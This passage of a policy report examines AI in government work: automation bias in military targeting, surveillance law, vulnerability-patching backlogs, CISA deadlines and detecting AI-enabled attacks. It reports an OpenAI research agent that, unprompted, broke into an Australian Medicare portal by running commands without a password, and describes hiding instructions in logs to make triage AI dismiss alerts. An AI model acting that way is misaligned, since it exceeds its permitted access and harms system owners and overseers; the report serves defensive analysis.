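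People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed staff. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error. He thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also said that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

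### Why people accept wrong answers

More reviewers will not help if they simply agree with the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads people to follow bad advice even when better evidence is available, as when a targeting officer approves a school as a target because Maven labels it a base. It also leads them to miss problems that the software failed to flag, as when an analyst never looks for the port records.

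Chatbots may make the problem worse. In January 2026, researchers at Wharton found that people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. The two studies, both described in Defense One (2026), suggest that an analyst should ask a model what a ship is carrying rather than ask it to confirm that the cargo is nuclear.

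Experiments support some remedies better than others:

| Remedy | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Training people about automation bias | They followed less bad advice, but missed just as many problems that the software had not flagged |
| Adding a second person | Two-person crews made both errors as often as people working alone |
| Holding people accountable for accuracy | They made fewer errors of both kinds |
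| Making people think before they see the AI's answer | They relied less on wrong advice than people who saw the answer with an explanation, but disliked the designs that worked best |

The first two results come from *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), and the third from a companion study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Both studies used simulated flight tasks. The fourth comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. None of these experiments involved targeting staff in a war, where fatigue and fear of the enemy may change how people behave.

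A staff can start by having imagery analysts describe a building before the software reveals its label. If a target needs two reviewers, they should work separately from different evidence, because two people who look at the same screen may reassure each other. Commanders should hold reviewers accountable for accuracy as well as speed, because a reviewer who gets into trouble for delaying a strike, but never for approving a bad one, will learn to approve strikes.

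Exercises with planted errors, like those suggested earlier for training, can also show how much review time a staff needs. If reviewers approve 12 of 40 false targets when they have five minutes for each but only 4 when they have 30, the commander can see that the extra 25 minutes per target prevented eight wrong approvals.

### The legal work

American agencies generally need a court order to target the communications of a "US person", a term that includes permanent residents as well as citizens. They must also limit how they keep and share what they collect about such people by accident. A model can strain these rules by combining thousands of individually harmless records into a detailed picture of someone's life. Before analysts start using a model, lawyers therefore have to decide which collections it may combine and for what purposes, and engineers have to build those limits into the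 search tools. Someone should then test whether a carelessly worded question can get around them.

The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows that the United States failed to do so. Better tools may raise this standard, because it is harder to call a check infeasible when software can do it in seconds.

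NSPM-11 confirms that commanders remain responsible for attacks they approve with the help of AI. That responsibility means little if they see only a one-page summary, so the summary should state how old the main evidence is, which alerts staff dismissed and which checks they skipped. The supplier's contract may add limits, such as Anthropic's requirement that humans make all targeting decisions.

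Reviewing a decision later depends on records made at the time. Besides the usual logs of the model's work, the staff should save the images and database entries as reviewers saw them, along with each reviewer's name, time spent and objections. Anyone who dismisses an alert should have to type a reason, so that investigators can see who set aside the warning and why. At one minute each, typing reasons for 200 dismissals would take just over three hours. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary from Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of a rule requiring the Pentagon to pause after grave civilian harm, order an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

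Critics of NSPM-11 disagree about how much legal protection it removed. The Biden administration's policy came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum steps for managing risk. EPIC objects that the new memorandum has nothing equivalent. It also criticises a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the law protects many noncitizens too. A privacy filter based on that phrase alone might fail to protect permanent residents.

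Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks NSPM-11 largely continues earlier policy. He points out that the Biden memorandum also kept humans accountable, and that officials already expected to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons before Trump ordered them to. That directive mainly covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so even a strict new version might not govern software like Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve.

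The principle of human accountability survived without the detailed instructions for applying it, so EPIC and Horowitz can both be right. Horowitz's co-author, Nguyen, wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law so that the executive does not decide alone where the limit lies. Until Congress acts, an agency's lawyers could still use the old list of high-impact uses to decide which projects need closer review.

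## Finding and fixing flaws in government software

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone installs a fix. In May 2026, Anthropic said that progress in software security now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI models find.

### Eight steps from inventory to repair

The table shows each step in finding and fixing a flaw. Models can help at every step, but each step can also stall because of problems a model cannot solve.

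| Step | What models can speed up | What still has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| List systems | Matching network scans with purchase records | Offices that know about forgotten or contractor-run systems |
| Scan | Reading code and trying out attacks | Legal permission, and access to the code |
| Confirm | Reproducing the flaw and merging duplicate reports | An analyst to decide whether the report is right |
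| Rank | Looking up whether attackers already use the flaw | Someone who knows what the system does and who can reach it |
| Write or obtain a fix | Drafting a patch for code the agency owns | The supplier, if the agency does not own the code |
| Test | Writing and running tests | Staff who know how the system should behave |
| Install | Preparing the update for each machine | Permission to take the system offline |
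| Check | Repeating the original attack | An analyst to confirm the result and look for earlier intruders |

How long a fix takes depends heavily on who owns the code. An agency might write its own benefits website and buy its payroll software from a company, and both might include open-source components, which volunteers often maintain. The agency can fix the code it wrote, but it usually has to report flaws in the rest and wait for others to fix them. In the spring of 2026, businesses used an Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source projects had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to the businesses fixing their own code.

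Models can draft patches in minutes, but the patches need careful review. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models wrote a patch in one attempt, revised it after automated checks, or explored the code freely. The researchers also varied how accurate and complete the instructions were. Few patches succeeded overall. Some fixed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without removing the cause.

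The sample was only six flaws, all difficult, and both companies have since released stronger models. Simple flaws, such as a missing check on the length of an input, are probably much easier to repair. Even so, an agency should not install a model's patch just because it passes the tests. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also found that AI's best results in monitoring and repair still came from pilots and controlled settings.

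Organizations may have to delay installing a patch even when it works. A tax agency cannot easily shut down its filing system in the last week before the deadline, and a hospital cannot restart a patient monitor whenever its IT staff are free. The agency can shorten the delay by keeping a second copy of the system that takes over during updates. It should also decide in advance who can order an emergency shutdown.

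### How a backlog grows

Suppose scanners send an agency 500 reports a week, of which 400 (80%) are valid. If its programmers fix 150 flaws a week, the backlog grows by 250 a week and reaches 3,000 in twelve weeks. If confirming each report takes two hours, the agency needs 1,000 hours of work a week, or 25 people working 40-hour weeks. At the 30 productive hours a week assumed in earlier examples, it needs about 33 people.

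| Case | Real flaws found a week | Staff who confirm reports | Flaws fixed a week | Backlog after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 25 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Twice as much scanning | 800 | 50 | 150 | 7,800 |
| Twice as many fixes | 400 | 25 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Fixes keep up with findings | 400 | 25 | 400 | 0 |

Doubling the scanning requires 25 more analysts and fixes nothing. If the agency doesn't hire them, half the reports will go unread.

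Fixing flaws faster helps. At 12 hours per fix, 150 fixes a week take 45 programmers. Fixing all 400 would take 120 programmers, or the same 45 if models and better test systems cut the time per fix to four and a half hours. That time has to include testing and installation, since a fix drafted in five minutes is little use if the programmer still spends ten hours checking it.

The agency could also scan less and, as in the benefits website example, have analysts spend some of their time on repairs. The 25 analysts and 45 programmers work a combined 2,800 hours a week, which is enough to handle about 240 reports and fix all of the roughly 190 real flaws among them, rather than only 150. But the flaws missed by the reduced scanning would remain in the code, and an attacker with a similar model might find them. An agency therefore has reason to keep scanning its most exposed systems even when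 it cannot repair everything, provided it protects the list of findings and fixes the worst flaws first.

Ranking flaws by urgency can make the backlog much less dangerous. When CISA analysed one large agency, it found that 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If the same shares applied to the 400 flaws found each week in the example, 160 would have deadlines, including four that needed a fix within three days. The programmers have time to fix 150 a week. If they fixed the flaws with deadlines first, the backlog after twelve weeks would still be 3,000, but only 120 of those would have deadlines. The shares may be different for new flaws in an agency's own code, but the head of a repair team should still report the backlog of flaws with deadlines separately from the total.

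A model's severity ratings are not reliable enough to decide which flaws to fix first. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical. Anthropic reported that 91% were real but only 62% deserved either rating. A team that relied on those ratings would have spent much of its urgent repair time on flaws that could wait.

### What Project Glasswing has fixed

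Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers the best public evidence of such a backlog. The company gives selected partners access to Mythos and also scans open-source software itself. It publishes running totals on a dashboard and keeps a separate ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger of 2 November 2026, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard for the same day listed 629 patched out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). It is unclear why the two counts of fixes differ so much. On either count, maintainers had patched fewer than one in eight of the reported flaws.

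Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes earlier totals from the dashboard, which can be used to calculate how fast the backlog grew.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23 a week. The number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share patched doubled. Some recent reports were still within the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before it publishes a flaw, so more patches should follow. But as early as May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

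The backlog of possible flaws waiting for review before they can be reported is even longer. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. If each review takes two hours, a team of 25 would need more than a year to finish the rest. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that human review was the bottleneck and announced free scans for projects that sign up. The maintainers of those projects have to sort the findings themselves, so the service shifts much of the work to people who were already short of time.

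The quality of the reports is disputed. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and 63% of the flaws reported by November had gone to maintainers without the firms' review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low severity and were still assessing nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Even if all nine were real, only 44% of the reports would be valid. At that rate, an agency would spend four and a half hours checking reports for each real flaw, compared with two and a half in the example above.

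Curl is only one project, and other maintainers may get better reports. An agency should therefore measure what share of the reports about its own code are valid before it decides how many analysts to hire.

Two parts of Garrity's criticism are weaker. The first relies on the ledger, which recorded only 15 more fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's total findings grew by nearly 12,000. The ledger probably missed many of the recent fixes, since the dashboard shows about 23 patches a week since May. The second treats a jump in duplicates, to more than 1,650, as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. More than a fifth of the ledger's entries were duplicates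 of this kind. An agency that scans the same code repeatedly should expect duplicates too, and merge them before anyone spends two hours on each report.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is some evidence against the most alarming claims about Mythos, but the count leaves out the thousands of flaws that are still secret, and attackers may have had few chances to use flaws that maintainers fixed before publication.

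Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the open-source figures leave out the flaws Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft said the number of new patches it releases would "continue trending larger for some time".

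These companies have paid engineers and control their own code, so they can repair it much faster than volunteers. But agencies benefit only after they install the repairs. Installing five times as many patches takes less than five times as long if they arrive in one update, but a larger update is more likely to break something and needs more testing. Better scanning at Microsoft or Palo Alto Networks can therefore create more work for a government IT office that has never used Mythos.

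### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, combines two earlier ones. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out four questions for ranking a flaw:

- Can people reach the vulnerable system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used?
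- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control of the system?

If a flaw meets all four tests, the agency has three days to deal with it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least dangerous flaws can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA publishes the results of the last three tests for every flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each agency must apply the first test itself, and needs an accurate list of its systems to do so. CISA therefore requires agencies to identify and tag every system that outsiders can reach, and to update their lists of internet addresses every quarter.

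The ranking works less well for flaws that an agency discovers in its own code. These generally have no entry in the public catalogue, so the agency's analysts must judge for themselves how easily an attacker could automate the attack and how much control it would give. They should also consider what the system holds, because a flaw that gives partial control of a database of undercover officers may matter more than one that gives total control of a public events calendar.

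Three days is much faster than most organisations have managed. Officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cited Verizon's annual study of breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median full fix took 43 days. CISA hopes agencies can speed up by putting off low-risk repairs. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

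Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that an agency can comply without a patch by disabling the vulnerable system or taking it off the internet. This option helps when a supplier needs more than three days to write a fix. But an agency that has not decided who may disconnect a system could spend most of the three days looking for someone to approve it.

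An agency must also avoid destroying evidence. CISA's guidance recommends identifying the affected systems within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue. It also recommends collecting evidence before installing the patch, because restarting a computer can erase traces of an intruder from its memory. The agency should then produce a report within 48 to 72 hours. A small agency with no night staff may need a contractor to meet these deadlines.

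Agencies have already faced similar deadlines. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had two days to deal with flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites. The flaws could let hackers take over government web servers without a password, and attackers were already using them.

Civilian agencies must meet the new timelines by 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how many can. FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for cloud suppliers to adopt matching rules. The directive binds contractors who run federal systems only if their contracts require it, and CISA told agencies to review those contracts. The directive excludes national security systems and certain systems run by the military and intelligence agencies.

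CISA has little power to enforce its orders. Under a 2021 directive, agencies had to report on their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline in a later order on cloud security, and 78 still did not comply in February 2026. Homeland Security's inspector general blamed CISA's lack of authority.

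The budget office should ask why each deadline slipped before it decides on a remedy, because more authority would not give an agency the programmers it lacks. CISA also has to replace its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose departure DiMolfetta reported in October (*CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

### Getting tools to weaker defenders

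CISA can tell agencies what to fix, but many hospitals, utilities and local governments would struggle to fix flaws in their own software even with a frontier model. Their weaknesses affect national security too, since a military base may depend on a civilian port or water supply. Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government programme with three tasks, which they call triage, translation and distribution.

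*Triage* means choosing whom to help first. A government can start with organisations that protect many others, such as cloud companies and firms that run security for their customers, or with those whose failure would do the most harm. Ee and Kraprayoon would prioritise energy, water, transport and communications, and consider how long each service would take to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes might be back in hours, whereas a damaged water plant could take days. Among military systems, they put those that control nuclear weapons first.

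They also want software that many sectors share to get early attention. Attackers recently slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a package used in many AI agents, to steal passwords and other credentials from anyone who installed it. Network devices such as firewalls are another priority because they are exposed to the internet and have broad access to the networks behind them. The security firm Mandiant found that the four most exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks.

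*Translation* means turning a general model into a tool for a particular workplace. National laboratories could build digital twins, detailed software copies of control systems, so that engineers can test a tool without risking the real equipment. Operators would try the tool and report what went wrong, and developers would improve it. The tool would act on its own only after it had proved reliable.

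UPGRADE, a programme run by the US health research agency ARPA-H, is investing more than $40 million in tools that automatically find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. It brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff, and one team is building digital twins of whole hospitals. A hospital might have an infusion pump, a scanner and a records system from three suppliers, and a patch for one could stop it from communicating with the others. Engineers can use the twin to find such problems before they affect patients.

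Ee and Kraprayoon suggest similar programmes for water utilities, ports and power grids, but they give no results from UPGRADE. Before copying it, officials should find out whether its tools shorten the time from finding a flaw to installing the fix in a real hospital. Governments could also give companies a reason to build such tools by promising to buy those that meet a set standard and use them on government networks.

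*Distribution* means getting the tools into use. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work alongside the operators, as Palantir does with its military and intelligence customers. They also mention a proposal for a national service scheme that would train such engineers and send them to organisations that cannot afford their own.

The number of engineers would limit how many organisations this could reach. Working in pairs and spending a month at each organisation, 100 engineers could visit 600 a year. They would have to leave each organisation with someone who could run the tool, or it would be stuck at the next update. Cloud and security companies could reach the small organisations they already serve much more quickly, so engineers' visits make most sense for organisations with unusual equipment and a lot to lose.

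CSIS wants the executive branch to act as a clearinghouse that ranks vulnerabilities and shares guidelines, and Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. The ranking would complement the programme that Ee and Kraprayoon propose, because a water utility with a good tool would still need to know which of, say, 200 flaws to fix first. Funding open-source maintainers may be especially good value, since one repair can protect every agency that uses the software.

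The same approach could work inside a large department. A central team could choose the bureaus with the most dangerous systems, adapt a scanning tool to their code and lend them engineers until local staff could manage alone.

### Would basic security protect agencies more?

Many break-ins exploit known flaws. On 5 October the FBI removed a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture over a breach that exposed sensitive details of thousands of FBI employees, according to *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026). *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bureau's cyber chief blamed the contractor for not applying an available fix. The software was Oracle's PeopleSoft, according to *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI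 breach* (Woollacott, 2026). Using a frontier model to search for new flaws would not have helped, because Oracle already knew about this one and had released a fix.

The agencies that missed CISA's cloud security deadline had neglected similar basics. Some had not blocked outdated ways of logging in or enforced multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Critics can reasonably ask why such agencies should spend time on Mythos.

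The answer depends partly on how often attackers use unreported flaws. Suppose an agency faces 100 serious break-in attempts each year. All figures in the table are assumptions.

| How attackers try to get in | Attempts | Defence | Attempts it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 30 | Multifactor authentication | 27 |
| Known flaws with a fix available | 60 | Prompt patching | 48 |
| Flaws that nobody has reported | 10 | Scanning with a frontier model, then repair | 5 |

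The two basic measures stop 75 attempts, and scanning and repair with the frontier model stop five. If attackers with similar models made 100 attempts through unreported flaws instead of ten, scanning and repair would stop 50. The basic measures would still stop more, but an agency that relied on them alone would have no protection against those 100 attempts.

Multifactor authentication cannot stop an attacker who bypasses the login. One critical flaw on Anthropic's list let intruders do this in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, and gain an administrator's powers. Prompt patching helps only after someone has found the flaw and written a patch. Network separation helps in both cases, because an intruder who takes over the messaging server still cannot reach the payroll database. It protects against both known and unknown flaws, so it is one of the best investments for an agency that expects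 to fall behind on repairs.

Models can also do some of the basic work, such as comparing lists of systems, looking for accounts without multifactor authentication and helping staff decide which patches to install first. Much of this does not need a frontier model. Even Anthropic, which would profit from more scanning, advised defenders in May to patch faster, enforce multifactor authentication and keep thorough logs. It noted that such controls help even when a patch does not arrive in time.

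The objection is therefore right that most agencies should start with basic security. An agency that has not enforced multifactor authentication or installed the patches it already has should do so before it asks for a more powerful scanner. After that, its own custom software is a good place to use a frontier model, because Microsoft and the open-source volunteers will not search that code for it. The agency should begin with one system that faces the internet and has programmers ready to repair it, and add another when they have fixed the urgent flaws in the first.

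## Detecting AI-enabled attacks and responding to incidents

Some intruders will get in before an agency finishes repairing its systems. How much harm they do depends on how quickly the agency notices them and cuts off their access.

### What AI changes for a defender

On 22 June 2026, the heads of cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned leaders in government and business that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. They wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They expect AI to make attacks faster and more complex, let less skilled people carry them out, and shorten the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it.

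Attack speed matters most at night and at weekends. The Australian government has told its agencies that AI is cutting attack timelines from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A security team working office hours might catch an intruder who needs four days, but an intruder who needs six hours can finish before anyone arrives. The lower skill needed for attacks matters most to small agencies, which expert hackers may not have thought worth their time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks capable open-source models are likely to make it easier for many groups to build attack tools.

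The Five Eyes agencies gave no cases or figures, but some cases are public. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, though the AI sometimes reported invalid passwords. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, although nobody had told them to attack either.

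Fully automated attacks on infrastructure remain harder to document. In *SoK* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 226 sources on AI and critical infrastructure. They found the best evidence for attacks in which AI assists people or works partly alone. Attackers still need to understand a particular plant before they can damage its industrial equipment. The head of the NCSC nevertheless expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to the agency's *Cyber chief*.

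Official statistics don't show how much AI has contributed to attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, recorded more than 1,500 incidents in 2025–26, up 20% (Mills, *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia*, 2026). It also issued more than 4,400 warnings, up 80% (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, 2026). AI may explain some of the increase, but so may better monitoring by the ASD.

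The Five Eyes agencies mostly recommend basic security measures, such as faster patching and tighter access controls. They also want defenders to rehearse for incidents and use AI to spot unusual behaviour. Australian officials have told agencies that effective defence does not require the most advanced models.

### From a log entry to a contained attack

Detection starts with logs of events such as sign-ins, opened files and network connections. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) put logging first among its four priorities for organisations. An agency should store copies of its logs where an intruder who takes over a machine cannot delete them.

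Software then compares the events with known signs of attack and with normal behaviour. For example, if a payroll clerk's account signs in from abroad at 3 a.m. and opens 5,000 files, the software raises an alert. An analyst then checks whether the clerk is travelling and what else the account has touched. If the sign-in looks hostile, the analyst contains the attack by disabling the account and disconnecting the affected machines.

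An alert is useless if nobody acts on it. Australia's privacy regulator alleges that the health insurer Medibank or its partners missed or ignored alerts before hackers stole its data in 2022, according to iTnews' *Medibank allegedly missed EDR alerts before data breach*. They allegedly had up to six weeks to act.

Thapa and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the total time from the start of an incident to its containment. Suppose an intruder needs six hours to reach a sensitive database. The software raises an alert after ten minutes, but an analyst takes three hours to get to it and another hour to investigate. The analyst then spends four hours finding someone with the authority to disconnect the system, and disconnecting it takes another 30 minutes. Containment takes eight hours and 40 minutes in total, so the intruder reaches the database first. Faster detection software could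 save at most ten minutes. If the analyst had permission in advance to disconnect the system, the total would fall to four hours and 40 minutes, soon enough to protect the database.

### The false-alarm problem

Alerts wait in queues because most of them are false. Suppose an agency logs a million events a day, ten of them malicious. Its software catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The software would still produce about 1,000 false alerts and 10 true ones each day. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

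| Case | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 21 |
| Software catches 99.9% of malicious events | 1,000 | 10 | 21 |
| Ten times as many malicious events | 1,000 | 99 | 23 |
| Twice as many harmless events | 2,000 | 10 | 42 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 2.3 |

A tenfold increase in malicious events adds only two shifts, because harmless events cause nearly all the work. An agency that gives its staff thousands of AI agents could therefore overload its own security team, since every file the agents open adds to the log. The agency should train its detection software on the agents' normal activity before deploying them widely.

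Only about one alert in 100 points to a real attack. An analyst who checks 48 alerts in a shift will see a real attack about once every two days, and may get used to dismissing alerts. False alerts are also a problem for automatic containment. If the software disconnected a machine after every alert, it would cut off about 1,000 harmless machines a day.

### What AI triage can take over

A model can do much of the routine work of handling alerts. It can collect the related log entries, group alerts that belong to one incident, summarise them for an analyst and dismiss those with an obvious innocent explanation. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the false alerts but also 5% of the true ones. Analysts then have about 109 alerts a day to check, which takes 2.3 shifts instead of 21.

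The model would also dismiss about 180 malicious events a year, five times as many as the original software missed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many analysts the agency has. Five analysts can check 240 alerts a day. Without the model, they would check about a quarter of the alerts and, if they chose them at random, find two or three of the ten malicious events. With the model, they could check every remaining alert and find nine. An agency with 21 analysts on duty would find more without letting the model dismiss any alerts.

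An intruder often sets off several alerts, so if the model wrongly dismisses one, analysts may still catch the intruder through another. But an attacker who learns how to make one alert look harmless could do the same to the rest. The agency can measure this risk by regularly staging attacks of its own and counting how many the model dismisses. Rereading a random sample of dismissed alerts is less useful, because an analyst in the example who reread 50 a day would find a hidden attack only about once every five weeks.

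Attackers can also target the AI that triages alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that poorly designed AI defences can open new paths into a network if they have too much access, rely on untrusted input or act automatically without safeguards. Logs can include text that outsiders enter, such as usernames typed into a login page, so an attacker could hide an instruction there telling the AI to ignore the alert.

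The triage model should therefore be able to read logs but not change them or switch off other defences. It could safely disconnect an office laptop for an hour, but in a power station an automatic shutdown might do as much harm as the attack. Thapa and colleagues also warn that several automated protection systems could react to one another and make a disturbance worse.

### Early warning

A government can prepare better if it knows what foreign models can do before attackers use them. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to set up a team to track rival countries' computing infrastructure, models, research, movement of technical talent and plans for using AI. Part of this is secret intelligence work, but public tests of foreign models can also help.

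They would turn this information into a set of indicators, each linked in advance to a response such as tighter export controls or more money for automated defence. Without that link, officials may agree that a threat is growing and then spend months debating what to do. Rosen and Covino do not set thresholds, so the ones below are hypothetical.

| Indicator | Threshold | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
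| Tests of a downloadable foreign model | It completes half of its attacks on a simulated company network (Kimi K3 completed one in ten) | Agencies staff their security centres at night and take non-essential systems off the internet |
| Computing power abroad | A rival finishes a much larger cluster than any it has used before | Intelligence agencies seek more information about the models it trains, and officials review export controls |
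| Attacks by AI agents | Five organisations report the same technique within a week | CISA tells every agency how to recognise and block it within a day |
| Theft of a frontier model | The developer confirms that someone has copied the weights | Defenders assume that attackers have the model, and bring forward urgent repairs |

The thresholds should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Night staffing costs money, but an agency can stop it after a month. Export controls can damage trade and relations for years, so officials should want stronger evidence before tightening them.

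Public tests may also give little warning. Rosen and Covino point out that developers often use their best models internally before release, and a rival government could keep its best model secret. Attackers can download a public model as soon as testers can. The responses therefore have to be ready before the indicator reaches its threshold.

Warnings also have to reach people who can use them. Rosen and Covino want the intelligence office to combine secret reports with CAISI's knowledge of the industry, then share versions that people with lower clearances can read. They also propose an exchange through which AI and cloud companies would help detect and disrupt hostile agents. The companies could contribute a great deal by pooling what they know, because an attacker may spread an operation across several suppliers, each of which sees only part of it.

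### The Medicare breach

All of these measures might have missed the agent that broke into an Australian government website on 19 June 2026, three days before the Five Eyes warning. The agent belonged to an American company and had no hostile operator. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

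OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw personal information or patient records, deleted data or kept its access.

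| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 days or more |
| From the email's arrival until staff saw it | About 36 hours |
| From then until they confirmed the flaw | 4 days |
| From then until the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator knew | 4 days |

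OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed the address Services Australia uses for public tips about flaws. Staff found the message in a daily check the next afternoon and began validating the flaw after the weekend. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

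OpenAI accounts for about 83 of the 92 days. But a duty to report within three days of discovery would have moved the news up only about 26 days, to mid-August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. To shorten that period, developers would have to monitor agents while they run, at least when an agent can reach the internet and lacks normal safeguards.

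The nine days the government took are partly understandable. A public inbox for tips probably receives many worthless reports, and the agency's staff and testers confirmed this report within two working days of starting to check it. According to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*, a 2024 national audit found the agency poorly prepared to keep its services running after a major cyber incident, but this breach did not test that ability.

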